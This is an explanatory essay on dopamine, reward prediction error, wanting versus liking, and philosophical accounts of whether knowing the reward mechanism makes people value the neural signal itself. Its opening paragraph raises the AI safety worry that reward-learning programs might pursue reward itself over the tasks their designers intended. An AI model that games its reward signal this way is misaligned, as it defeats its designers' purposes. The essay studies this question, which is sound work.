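# Whether people who learn the neuroscience of reward come to value the neural signal itself

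## How the brain implements reward, and what valuing the signal would mean

Humans and other animals learn partly through reward. When something turns out well, an event in the brain makes the animal more likely to repeat what led to it. Neuroscientists have studied how this works since the 1950s, so people can now know roughly how their own reward works. The question is whether that knowledge changes what they want. AI safety researchers ask a similar question about computer programs that learn from reward, which might come to pursue the reward itself instead of the tasks their designers intended.

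Suppose a woman who likes sweets reads that a burst of activity in a small group of neurons accompanies her enjoyment and helps to explain why she keeps going back for more. She might go on wanting sweets as before and treat the burst as one more fact about her nervous system. She might come to want the burst as well as the sweets. Or she might decide that she wanted the burst all along, and that sweets are an inefficient way to get it. To choose between these possibilities, we need some idea of what the burst is and how closely it is linked to the pleasure.

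### Dopamine neurons and the prediction error

Neuroscientists mostly use the word "reward" for things in the world. Schultz (2010), in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, defines rewards as objects or events that animals approach and consume, learn from, choose and enjoy. By that definition, a sweet is a reward. The reward signal is a separate event, in a brain or in a training program, that strengthens whatever led to it.

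Juechems and Summerfield point out in *Where does value come from?* that animals aren't given rewards directly, as a program is given points in a video game. The taste of an apple reaches the brain as a sensation like any other, and the brain has to work out what it is worth. That worth varies with the state of the animal. A hamburger is worth less to someone nervous before an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian.

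The best-known candidate for the reward signal in mammals is the firing of dopamine neurons. These cells are in the midbrain and release the chemical dopamine in regions further forward, including the nucleus accumbens, an area important for motivation. According to Schultz, 75 to 80 percent of them respond to an unexpected bit of food or drink with a burst that starts within 0.1 seconds and lasts less than 0.2 seconds.

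In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published recordings of dopamine neurons in macaque monkeys that received drops of juice. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* recounts that the neurons fired when juice came unexpectedly. Once a visual cue reliably preceded the juice, they fired at the cue instead. When the cue appeared and no juice followed, their firing dropped below its usual rate. Their firing tracked the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected.

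The three authors had a formula to compare with the recordings, from a method that computer scientists had developed in the 1980s under the name of temporal-difference learning. *Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders* gives it in a form equivalent to this one:

error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward that arrives now. V(s) is the total reward the learner expected from the situation it was in, and V(s′) is the total it expects from the situation it has entered. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each step, the learner adds a fraction of the error to V(s).

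Suppose the woman hears the rustle of a wrapper, and a moment later a friend hands her a sweet worth r = 1. Let γ be 0.9, and let her correct her estimate by half of each error. V(rustle) starts at 0, and nothing more follows the sweet, so V(s′) = 0. The first error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, which raises V(rustle) to 0.5. The second is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises it to 0.75. After many repetitions, V(rustle) is close to 1 and the sweet causes almost no error. The rustle now causes an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, because she expected nothing before she heard it. If the wrapper is empty, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The monkeys showed the same pattern, in which the burst moved from the juice to the cue and there was a dip when the juice didn't come.

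Sands, Batten and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*, found the same shift in healthy people. They measured rapid changes in dopamine in the lining of the nose while volunteers learned to expect a drink in one task and money in another. In both tasks, the dopamine peak moved from the reward back to the cue. The measurements came from the nose, far from the nucleus accumbens, so they show that the pattern occurs in people but not what happens in the brain's reward regions.

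There is also evidence that the firing causes learning. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats. The rats then learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored.

Schultz notes that repeating the same reward does not activate dopamine neurons, so only rewards that keep improving would continue to reinforce behaviour by this route. A sweet at three o'clock every day could still taste good after the dopamine burst had dwindled to nothing. That would suit the woman if she wanted sweets, but if she wanted bursts, she would do better to have her sweets at random times and expect very little. Even that would not help her for long, because once her expectations are accurate, the positive and negative errors average out to zero.

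### A theory under dispute

Many neuroscientists now doubt that the prediction error theory of dopamine is complete, or even correct. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field to either improve the theory considerably or abandon it. Dopamine neurons differ from one another more than the early recordings suggested, and many show nothing like a prediction error. Some conflicting findings require only a small change to the theory. For instance, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. This fits the formula if value rises more and more steeply near the goal. Other findings are harder to reconcile with the theory. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* reports that dopamine is critical for learning about events that carry no reward.

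*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) challenges the theory more directly. The researchers taught thirsty mice that a short tone meant sugar water. One group waited about a minute between each reward and the next tone, and the other waited about ten minutes. The first group needed 94 pairings on average before they began licking at the tone, and the second needed fewer than nine. Measured in hours of training, the two groups learned equally fast, so the first group's extra pairings did not speed up learning. Standard versions of the theory treat each pairing as a unit of learning and do not predict this. Burke and colleagues propose that the brain learns backwards, using each reward to work out what came before it.

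Qian and colleagues defend the prediction-error account. They found that extra rewards weakened animals' learned association more when the rewards came without a cue than when another cue signaled them, which suggests that the brain learns by looking forward from cue to reward. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that the animals may have treated the different cues as the same, in which case the backward-looking account would predict the same result.

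The definition of a reward signal holds however the dispute is resolved, since it depends only on how an event affects later behaviour. The dispute matters more to someone who says she wants dopamine, because she may be asking for a chemical that her brain also releases in response to surprises she has no reason to care about.

### Wanting, liking and learning

In *Pleasure systems in the brain*, Berridge and Kringelbach (2015) argue that the brain produces the attraction to a sweet and the enjoyment of it separately, though the two seem like a single experience. They divide reward into three components. Liking is the pleasure of having the thing. Wanting is the pull toward it, which a sight or smell can trigger, and which can differ from what a person would say on reflection that she wants. Learning is forming associations and knowledge about what leads to what.

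Researchers study liking in animals through facial expressions, because human babies, apes and rats all lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the experiment that did most to separate wanting, liking and learning. Researchers used a toxin to destroy nearly all of the dopamine neurons that project to a rat's reward regions, leaving about 1 percent of the normal dopamine. The rats never ate, drank or sought any other reward of their own accord. Yet when the experimenters ran a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as healthy rats do. They also learned to gape at the sweet taste when the experimenters trained them to avoid it. The rats had lost wanting but kept liking and at least one kind of learning.

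Researchers can also increase one component of reward without changing another. Berridge and Kringelbach describe a spot of about one cubic millimetre in the rat's nucleus accumbens where an opioid drug doubles how much the rat licks its lips when it tastes sugar. Dopamine stimulation at the same spot makes the rat eat more but doesn't affect the lip-licking.

Some evidence is harder to square with a separation between wanting and enjoyment. Rats drink in bursts of licks, and longer bursts generally go with better-tasting solutions. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* points out that drugs that block dopamine shorten the bursts, much as watering down the sugar does, which looks like a loss of enjoyment. Berridge and Kringelbach take the shorter bursts as a sign of weaker wanting. The disagreement is about which behaviour measures enjoyment in rats, since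 they can't report it. But patients with Parkinson's disease, which severely depletes dopamine, still give sweet tastes normal ratings for pleasantness. With this result, the evidence favours separation, and it is one reason most researchers dropped the older theory that dopamine is pleasure.

So if the woman decides she wants the burst because she thinks it is the pleasure, she is mistaken about her own brain.

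### Four things a person might value

When she says that she values "the reward", she could mean any of four things. She could mean the outcome, which here is the sweet, or the pleasant feeling. She could also mean a device or drug that produces the feeling, as some people are attached to a particular pipe or brand. Or she could mean the neural event itself, the firing of those cells, regardless of how it feels or what causes it. Schultz (2015) distinguishes reward as a theoretical quantity from the neuronal signals that physically implement it, and someone who values the neural event values the implementation.

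In daily life the four usually occur together, so her behaviour gives little clue to which of them she cares about. We can find out by asking which she would keep if she could not have all four.

| What she can have | What she goes without | What she values if she still wants it |
|---|---|---|
| The sweet, on a day when a heavy cold has removed all its taste | The pleasure | The outcome |
| The full pleasure of a sweet, by a route that leaves her dopamine neurons quiet | The sweet and the neural event | The feeling |
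| Her usual capsule, which she knows to be empty | The drug's effects, felt and unfelt | The device |
| A burst in her dopamine neurons that she cannot feel | The sweet and the pleasure | The neural event |

Few people would bother with a sweet they could not taste, so most people who eat sweets probably want the feeling. But many parents would want their children to do well even if they themselves would never hear of it, so that wish cannot be for a feeling of their own. The last row is harder to accept for its own sake, because a person would have to care about an event in her midbrain that made no difference to anything she could notice.

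The test works only if she has no further reason for her choice. A patient who asks for brain stimulation so that he can go back to work is choosing the work. She also has to know what she is choosing. Robinson and Berridge describe a study in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users felt nothing from either and said that both were worthless, yet they pressed the cocaine button more often, and many insisted that they had tried the two equally. The study shows that people can want a drug without feeling any effect from it. It leaves open whether anyone values the signal, because people who do not know that they prefer an option have not decided that it is worth having.

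Even if the reward signal shaped everyone's desires, it doesn't follow that everyone already values the signal. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) separates two roles that standard reinforcement learning gives to one quantity. A reward signal updates a learner's estimates of value, and it is also supposed to be what the learner is trying to get. The formula shows how a signal can play the first role without the second. The error corrects V, which is the value of situations such as hearing a wrapper rustle. The woman would value the burst only if "a burst in my dopamine neurons" became one of the situations to which she attaches a value, and nothing in the formula guarantees that it will.

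De Font-Reaulx thinks reward signals serve as evidence of value, much as signals from the retina serve as evidence of distance. A burst from an electrode would then resemble an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its source. This would explain how someone could learn all about the mechanism and still want only sweets, not the signal. But this is a claim about a rational agent, and de Font-Reaulx accepts that when a signal misleads consistently, as when sweetness stands in for healthy food, the learner's estimates never become accurate. We can find out how far actual people discount a signal whose source they know only by studying their behaviour.

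### Wireheading

Wireheading means producing one's own reward signal directly, without the things that normally cause it. The word comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send current through a wire into their own brains. Eating a sweet is not wireheading, even for someone who eats it purely for pleasure, because the sweet still causes the signal in the usual way.

The formula suggests why the woman might come to value the direct route more than any sweet. An ordinary reward produces a smaller error as the learner comes to expect it. But suppose an electrode forces the error to +1 every time, whatever the woman expects. With the same correction of one half, the value of pressing the button rises from 0 to 0.5, then to 1, then to 1.5, and never levels off. Dudhabhate and Costa mention a proposal that addictive drugs work somewhat like this, and add that researchers still debate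 it.

The desire to wirehead can vary greatly in strength. Someone with a weak wireheading drive wants more reward signal, other things equal. She would press a harmless button within reach to get it, but not if that meant missing her daughter's birthday. Someone with a strong wireheading drive wants the signal above everything else and would give up anything for it. The two drives differ in how much a person would sacrifice for the signal, so pressing a button that requires no sacrifice shows a weak drive at most.

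Nearly everyone wants to feel good, other things equal, but this amounts to a weak wireheading drive only if the good feeling counts as the signal. The rats that kept licking their lips with almost no dopamine are a reason to distinguish the feeling from the signal. A woman who would press the button for the pleasure, and stop when the pleasure stopped, has a drive toward the feeling. She would value the signal itself if she kept pressing for the neural firing alone, knowing that she would never feel it.

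## Why learning the mechanism might or might not change what a person wants

The woman who likes sweets now knows that neurons in her midbrain fire when a sweet turns out better than she expected. Philosophers and AI researchers have offered three accounts of how that knowledge could affect what she wants. On what we can call the target view, she wanted this neural signal all along and now knows what to go after. On the credit view, wants attach to whatever a person has in mind when an unexpected reward arrives, so she will come to want the signal only if she is thinking of it at that moment. On the evidence view, the signal is the brain's evidence that something is worth having, so a signal she produced herself would be faked evidence.

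### The target view

In *The Reward Event and Motivation* (1990), the philosopher Carolyn Morillo argued that neuroscience could tell us what desires are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sets out her reasoning in two stages, the first of which is about explanation. If we say that someone went to the shop because she wanted a sweet, we explain why she went. If wanting a sweet were only a disposition to go and get one, we would be saying that she went because she was disposed to go, which would not explain why she went. Morillo concludes that a desire must be separate from the action and able to cause it.

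Morillo draws on neuroscience to argue that an episode of pleasure is the release of dopamine by the reward system. She says this release, together with the person's beliefs about how to get things, also starts action. If a desire is whatever starts action, then desires are episodes of pleasure.

This does not yet show that the woman wanted the signal all along, because an event can move someone without being what she wants. Hunger pangs, for example, send people to the fridge, but people go there for food. The missing step comes from Morillo's 1995 book, which the philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, counts among the works that treat pleasure as a part of experience that attracts us by its own nature. If that is right, and pleasure is dopamine release, then dopamine release drew the woman to sweets in the first place. She should then regard sweets as one way of getting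 it and give them up for any way that is cheaper and safer.

The weak point in Morillo's argument is the claim that dopamine release and pleasure are the same event. Activity in the reward system coincides with pleasure, and drugs and electrodes that stimulate the system can cause pleasure. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we would expect the same if the release were only a normal cause of pleasure. Some drugs also cause pleasure without going through the reward system. The separation of wanting from liking counts against Morillo too. *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) made the case for that separation eight years after her article.

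A defender of Morillo could replace dopamine with whichever neural event turns out to be the pleasure. The argument would keep the same form, but it would support a drive toward the feeling, and the woman who read about dopamine would have read about the wrong event.

#### Butler's stone

More than two centuries before Morillo, the English clergyman Joseph Butler attacked the assumption that people want everything else for the sake of pleasure. His *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726) separates self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from particular appetites such as hunger, which aim at things outside us. Butler argues that the pleasure depends on the appetites. We enjoy eating food more than we would enjoy swallowing a stone because we already had an appetite for food. Some desires must therefore come before the pleasure, so they cannot be desires for that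 pleasure.

Hedonists often reply that whatever a person desires, the satisfaction is his own, so he is really pursuing his own pleasure. Butler answers that people can talk that way, but they will then need new words to distinguish someone who coolly works out what will benefit him from someone who ruins himself to take revenge or save a friend. Butler also thinks that a person with nothing but self-love could not be happy, since he would have no appetites to gratify.

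Butler's example of the stone doesn't prove that pleasure depends on a prior desire. Something in us must make food pleasant and stones unpleasant, but it could be an inborn reaction rather than a desire. Newborn babies lick their lips at their first taste of sugar, which they can hardly have wanted beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) adds that adults sometimes enjoy a fragrance or a sunset without any larger concern that would explain it. Electrodes are an even harder case for Butler, because if a current can cause pleasure directly, a person with no appetites left would still have something to pursue.

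Carruthers reverses Butler's order and explains desire through pleasure. When the woman considers buying a sweet, she imagines eating it, and the networks in her brain that assess value respond with some degree of pleasure. That pleasure becomes part of how she represents the plan. On this account, to want the sweet is to represent it as pleasant. The pleasure attaches to the imagined sweet and makes the sweet attractive, so the account is not a return to hedonism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing the philosopher Moritz Schlick, similarly observes that pleasure tends to draw us toward ends that are pleasant to envision, and not toward itself. Picturing a neuron may therefore give the woman none of the pleasure she gets from picturing a caramel.

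#### What a desire is for and what keeps it going

Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, separates two claims that hedonists tend to treat as one. According to inferential hedonism, people want other things only because they believe those things will bring them pleasure. According to reinforcement hedonism, people can want anything for its own sake, but such a desire lasts only if it is associated with pleasure, whatever the person believes. If someone wants world peace all her life and never gets it, a reinforcement hedonist would say that she still wants peace itself, and that her desire survives because she enjoys imagining it.

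The target view needs inferential hedonism or something close to it, but most neuroscientific findings about reward concern how desires form and persist, so they support reinforcement hedonism at best. Garson also endorses an evolutionary argument by Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson. Natural selection could have led parents to look after their children by making them care about the children directly, or by making them care only about their own pleasure and take pleasure in childcare. Sober and Wilson think the first design was just as available to evolution, used no more energy, and would have made parents more reliable. A parent of the second kind would have reason to leave the baby as soon as something pleased her more, such as a button that produced pleasure directly, if one were invented.

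There is also some direct evidence against inferential hedonism. Some people with Parkinson's disease who take L-DOPA, a medicine that restores dopamine, compulsively want more of it although they do not greatly enjoy it, and they may know that they don't. But Garson found no well-documented case of a person who strongly wanted something while expecting no pleasure from it, so a hedonist can still say that these patients expect a little pleasure.

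#### Schroeder's alternative

Timothy Schroeder agrees with Morillo that the dopamine-releasing reward system is the common cause of action, pleasure and some of the attention we pay to things we want, but he disagrees about what the system does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that pleasure is only one of its effects and that its main output is a kind of unconscious learning. In his view, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive this learning. The woman wants sweets because her brain's representation of her eating one helps to produce the learning signal.

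So the signal is part of her wanting but is not what she wants, just as a letter consists of ink without being about ink. When she reads about her dopamine neurons, she learns what her desires are made of, but this gives her no reason to revise them. By Schroeder's definition, she would want the signal only if her brain responded to "my dopamine neurons are firing" as it now responds to "I am eating a sweet". The thought itself would have to be rewarding, and reading about neurons doesn't normally make it so.

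Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly kept the core of this theory in a later book. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *In Praise of Desire*, they hold that neither a push to act nor a feeling of pleasure is essential to desire. This has the odd consequence that a creature that could neither move nor feel could still have desires, provided it could represent things and learn from them in the right way. Another objection, raised in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Three Faces of Desire*, a review of the book in which Schroeder first developed the theory, is that he relies on two senses of "reward". In ordinary speech, a reward is something a person deserves or has worked for. In learning theory, it is whatever strengthens the behaviour that led to it, and a theory of reward in this sense does not necessarily explain reward in the ordinary sense.

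Confusing the two meanings of "reward" also makes the view that people work for the neural signal itself look more obvious than it is. Everyone works for rewards in the ordinary sense, but it does not follow that anyone works for the midbrain event that scientists call by the same name.

### The credit view

*Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) describes the output of dopamine neurons as a global signal to the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and to the frontal cortex. A global signal does not identify its cause. After a good lunch, the brain still has to work out whether the soup, the company or the choice of restaurant should become more appealing. This is the problem of credit assignment, and how the brain solves it determines what people come to want.

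Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems that would learn roughly as brains do, describes a possible solution in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He asks us to imagine an agent who understands her world and makes plans, and a demon who can edit her desires. The demon sees how much reward arrives but understands nothing about the world. Whenever the reward differs from what the agent expected, the demon makes whatever she is thinking about more or less desirable to her.

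A person can want only things she has a concept of, so before she read about her dopamine neurons, she could not have wanted them to fire. Having the concept isn't enough, though. It becomes attractive only if her brain gives it credit for a reward, which happens only when there is a surprise. Byrnes calls the result "finders keepers". A child learns that candy predicts certain rewards. Years later, she learns that certain neural signals predict the same rewards. By then she already expects those rewards when she eats candy, so there is no surprise and the neural signals get no credit.

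#### Blocking, with numbers

Byrnes relates this to blocking, which the psychologist Leon Kamin demonstrated in rats in the 1960s. Kamin first taught rats that a noise came before a shock. Then he added a light, so that the noise and light together came before the same shock. When he later tested the light alone, the rats showed little fear of it. The light had come before the shock many times, but the rats could already predict the shock from the noise.

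In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a learning rule that reproduces this result. On each occasion, every cue that is present changes in value by the same amount:

change = 0.25 × (reward − total prediction)

The total prediction is the sum of the values of all the cues present. The learning rate of 0.25 was chosen for convenience. To apply the rule to the woman, we have to treat the concepts in her mind as cues. Byrnes does this, but Kamin's experiments do not test whether the rule applies to concepts.

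Suppose a sweet gives a reward of 1, and long experience has raised the value a woman places on "sweet" to 1. She has only just read about dopamine, so "neural signal" has a value of 0. When she eats a sweet while thinking about her neurons, the total prediction is 1 + 0 = 1. With a learning rate of 0.25, the value of "neural signal" changes by 0.25 × (1 − 1) = 0. It will still be 0 if she does this every day for a year.

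The result depends on the order in which she learned the two concepts. If she had been reading about neuroscience when she first tasted sweets, both concepts would have started at 0. The first sweet would have given each of them 0.25 × (1 − 0) = 0.25, the second would have added 0.125, and each would have approached 0.5. Since nearly everyone tastes sweets long before learning neuroscience, blocking favours sweets.

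Suppose someone laces a sweet with a drug, so that the total reward is 5. The woman knows about the drug and is also thinking about her neurons. Her total prediction is still 1, because only "sweet" has value so far. Each active concept gains 0.25 × (5 − 1) = 1.

| Concept | Value before | After a plain sweet, thinking of her neurons | After a laced sweet, thinking of the drug and her neurons | After a laced sweet, thinking of the drug only |
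|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Drug | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neural signal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is probably the usual case. People who take a drug have the pill, the glass or the company in front of them, and someone with an electrode has a button to press. Few of them are thinking about their midbrain. A large surprise overcomes blocking, but the person may well come to want the drug or the button. She could become desperate for it while remaining as indifferent to the neural event as before.

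The experiment by Steinberg and colleagues fits this picture. Their rats would have ignored the new cue because an older one already predicted the reward, an effect called blocking. When the researchers made the dopamine neurons fire at the moment of reward, blocking failed, and the rats learned to value the new cue and respond to it.

#### How secure is the argument?

Blocking keeps "neural signal" from gaining value only when the woman already predicts the reward, and sweets vary. If one is worth 1.4 and she has her neurons in mind, "neural signal" gains 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. Disappointing sweets will cancel this gain if she thinks about neurons equally often on good and bad days. But if she thinks about them mainly when something is unusually good, as someone who habitually calls every treat a dopamine hit might, then "neural signal" predicts extra reward and will gradually acquire a value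 of its own. So on the credit view, knowledge can create a mild taste for the signal, depending on when the person thinks about it.

Byrnes gives two more reasons to expect such a taste to be mild. Credit may go mostly to whatever comes just before the surprise, and the reward signal does not come before itself. The brain may also tend to credit things it can see, hear or taste over things it knows only in the abstract, though he says he is confused about how this second bias works. He expects the signal to get some credit now and then, alongside food, friendship and everything else, so he thinks nearly everyone has a weak wireheading drive and almost no one has a strong one. He is also unsure whether a desire for pleasure should count as a desire for the signal.

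The rule has a more serious limitation when applied to people, because it changes the value of a concept only when a reward arrives or fails to arrive. People sometimes change what they want by thinking. A man who hears that his favourite restaurant has rats in the kitchen can lose his appetite for it without eating there again. Since learning a fact can remove a desire, we can't rule out that it could also create one.

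#### Turner's pizza

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner gives the example of going out for pizza with friends after work. The first bite releases reward, which reinforces the thoughts that brought you there: that it would be fun to see your friends, that the pizza place was close, that it was time to get out your wallet. You become more likely to think these thoughts again in similar situations. None of them was about reward, so the experience has not brought you closer to wanting reward.

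Turner then changes the example so that you went for pizza because you thought eating it would activate your reward circuitry. The reward now reinforces that thought along with the others. You will act on such thoughts more often, get rewarded again, and gradually come to care about reward for its own sake. Even then, you would also have been thinking about the restaurant and the menu, so you would not come to care only about reward.

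On this argument, facts about dopamine become a risk only when a person uses them to decide what to do. A neuroscientist who doesn't apply them to his own choices should therefore be safer than a layman who plans his weekends around dopamine.

Turner's second argument, which does not depend on blocking, is that people judge wireheading by the particular things they have already learned to care about. Someone who cares about her dog can foresee that each press of the button would strengthen her tendency to press it, until she neglected the dog. That outcome is bad by her current values, so she leaves the button alone, however rewarding she expects it to be. Her own learning does not force her to try it either. People do not try everything, and they can keep away from a drug because they know what it would do. A learner that tried every option again and again would eventually discover the most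 rewarding drug on earth and travel any distance to get it.

This argument works best for someone who sees the danger coming and has not yet pressed the button. It gives her much less reason to refuse a button she could use for ten minutes on a Sunday without affecting the dog. Someone who has already pressed it a few hundred times may no longer judge by the same standard. Turner also accepts that some people care about reward for its own sake, and thinks most would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He takes this as a sign that experience weakly motivates people, but says he does not know how pleasure relates to the prediction error.

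### The evidence view

De Font-Reaulx arrives at the evidence view by asking what in a person could have the role that reward has in a learning program. One answer is the inborn signals that food, sex and injury set off, which are simple enough to teach a brain from birth. But if those signals were also what people ultimately seek, people would value love and science only as means to them, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that sets off the signals. We think people who behave a little like that, such as those who compulsively scroll through bad news, have a problem, and they can often resist the urge when they think about it.

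Another answer is that reward is the achievement of goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish. This fits what people say they want, but people have to learn goals like proving a theorem, and this learning must itself aim at something.

De Font-Reaulx avoids the problem by treating the inborn signals as evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value. He defines it by its role in a person's psychology, and it doesn't have to correspond to anything in the world. He imagines a man named Kurt who tries to maximise holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does in terms of holiness even if holiness doesn't exist.

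If reward is evidence, then it matters whether the person knows where it came from. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 20 percent chance that pressing an unfamiliar button is worthwhile. Suppose also that worthwhile things cause a burst in her brain 90 percent of the time and worthless things 10 percent of the time. She presses, and there is a burst. By Bayes' rule, the chance that pressing is worthwhile rises to

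(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

Now tell her that the button sends current into her dopamine neurons and causes a burst every time. The burst is then equally likely whether or not pressing is worthwhile, and the calculation becomes

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2

She has learned nothing, and would still learn nothing after a thousand more presses. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, by contrast, if each press delivers a reward of 5, the value of "button" rises from 0 to 1.25, then to about 2.19, and on toward 5. The calculation does not include what she knows about the wiring.

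On the evidence view, then, knowing the mechanism protects people from coming to value the signal. It can also change their wants directly, which the credit view has trouble explaining. In de Font-Reaulx's example, someone wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less. The same process could in principle make someone want the signal. If the woman became convinced that dopamine firing was what her sweets had been good for all along, she might start to want it after reading a single page. She does not, because she takes the firing to be a sign of something else.

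#### Values as something to be discovered

John Wentworth and David Lorell reach a similar position in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. They imagine a television showing a computer-generated video of an unfamiliar object, which they call a squirgle. No squirgle exists, but we can still learn about it, for instance by noticing a scratch on its side that we had missed. They think we learn about our own values in the same way, with the reward signals in our brains playing the role of the screen. In their view, a person has values to the extent that her reward signals are most simply described as the product of a consistent set of preferences.

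If half of the screen suddenly turned blue, we would conclude that the television had broken rather than that half of the squirgle had become a blue square, because we know that televisions fail in this way. Wentworth and Lorell think that a drug rush is similar. A person who feels one knows that drugs interfere with reward signals, so she attributes the rush to the drug rather than to a change in her values. When the signals change for years, as they do with age or after the birth of a child, she can reasonably say that her values have changed.

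This criterion may not have the intended result. If someone has used heroin daily for twenty years, a large part of his reward signals in that time involved heroin, and the simplest description of them might well include heroin among the things he values. To call the drug an intrusion, we would need some further reason to trust his other rewards more.

In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, Ainslie (2024) similarly argues that addictions reward people by the same process as any sensible choice, so nothing in the reward itself marks it as false. In his view, an addiction differs because the preference is temporary. People tend to overvalue whatever is close, roughly in proportion to 1 / (1 + delay). Suppose a drug is worth 6 and a clear head the next day is worth 10, with delays in days. A week ahead, the drug is worth 6 / 8 = 0.75 and the clear head 10 / 9 ≈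 1.11, so the person plans to stay sober. When the drug is in front of them, it is worth 6 and the clear head 10 / 2 = 5, so they take it and regret it the next morning. This reversal doesn't require them to be mistaken about where the rush came from. If their preference for the drug were stable, Ainslie thinks, we could not tell it from an ordinary goal, except perhaps by its effect on their evolutionary fitness.

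#### People who know and still crave

The comparison with optical illusions can be tested. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after we measure them, but we would rely on the measurement to cut a plank to that length. If learning about reward works the same way, a person who knows that a drug is driving her reward system might still feel drawn to the drug, but she should have no trouble ignoring that feeling.

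The patients who compulsively want more L-DOPA do not fit this description. Some of them seem to recognise that they get little from the extra doses but want them anyway. Many drug users have the same experience. A craving pushes a person to act, whereas someone who sees an illusion can still act on what they know despite the false appearance.

De Font-Reaulx can reply that his claim concerns rational agents. He also shows that even simple prediction-error learning arrives at true values as long as the signals are right on average, which they would not be under the influence of a drug. An actual brain might contain two kinds of learning, one that takes account of what a person knows and one that only adds up the signals. The gap between wanting and reflective choice makes this plausible. If so, learning the mechanism would change a person's considered judgment but leave much of the craving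 in place.

That would still be an important result, since this inquiry concerns what people value as well as what they crave. But people's considered judgments differ too. Byrnes, commenting on Wentworth and Lorell's essay, points out that some drug users say they like the drug and think it's awesome, while others say it hacked their reward system. He thinks the two groups differ in how they feel about being people who take the drug. If a user finds that thought appealing, he regards the desire for the drug as his own and plans to take it again. If he finds it shameful, perhaps for social reasons, he describes the craving as an intrusion from outside. Byrnes gives the more innocent example of someone made drowsy by an allergy pill. At first she blames the pill. Later she gives up on her work and goes to bed, and by then she regards going to bed as what she wants.

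If Byrnes is right, some people decide whether they want to be the sort of person who follows a signal before they decide whether it is false, rather than judging it by where it came from. The evidence view is a better description of people who already have some reason to distrust the signal than of people who are happy with it.

### What each view leads us to expect

We can compare the three views by what they predict about people who know something about their reward system and have a real or imagined way to act on it.

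| People | Target view | Credit view | Evidence view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who have only read about dopamine | They look for a direct route to the signal as soon as they believe there is one | They want nothing new, or acquire a slight taste for the signal if they often think about it when things go well | They go on wanting the things that cause the signal |
| Those who consider a machine that would give them any experience | They accept if it promises more of the signal than ordinary life | They refuse if it would cost them things they already care about | They refuse if they regard the experiences as misleading |
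| Patients with an electrode in a reward area | They give up other things for the current and say that it is what they always wanted | They come to want the button more with each use, whether or not they understand it | They lose interest once they know where the feeling comes from |
| Drug users who know the pharmacology | They use their knowledge to get more of the signal | They crave the drug and the things around it about as much as other users | They crave it less, or at least stop thinking it worthwhile |
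| Healthy people who can raise the signal without surgery | They do it as much as they can afford | Those who have tried it want it more than those who have only heard of it | They do it when it helps with something else |

People who have only read about dopamine, without experiencing a drug's effect on it, are the best test of the target view against the credit view. If the signal were their target, they should at least be looking for a way to get it. To test the credit view against the evidence view, the best group is drug users who understand the pharmacology, since they have both the knowledge and the experience. If they crave as much as users who know nothing about it, then knowing that the signal is false does not lead them to discount it, as people discount what they know to be an illusion.

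Defenders of each view can explain away results that don't fit it. Those who hold the target view can say that people refuse electrodes because they fear brain surgery, and those who hold the evidence view can say that addicts are irrational. The credit view is perhaps the hardest to refute, since we rarely know what a person was thinking about when the reward arrived. The most informative cases are therefore those where the signal is easy and safe to produce, the person knows what it is, and someone has asked her what she wants it for.

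## People who know about dopamine only from description

Steven Byrnes has never taken cocaine, but he knows how it works. It binds to the dopamine transporter, a protein that draws dopamine back into the neuron that released it, so dopamine builds up outside the cell. Byrnes is confident that taking cocaine would give him very intense feelings, yet he feels almost nothing when he imagines taking it. He concludes that the brain assigns credit readily when a person feels something intense firsthand, but hardly at all when the person hears about it or reads a neuroscience paper. He thinks this is why people become addicted to cocaine by using it and never by reading about it.

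Byrnes has read about what cocaine does to the brain but has not experienced it. If the reward signal itself were what he had wanted all along, he should feel some attraction to cocaine, since he has learned that it would give him more of that signal. His indifference is only weak evidence against this view, because he is one man describing his own reactions, and he already held the theory they support. He also has good reasons to avoid cocaine, which may suppress any attraction before he notices it.

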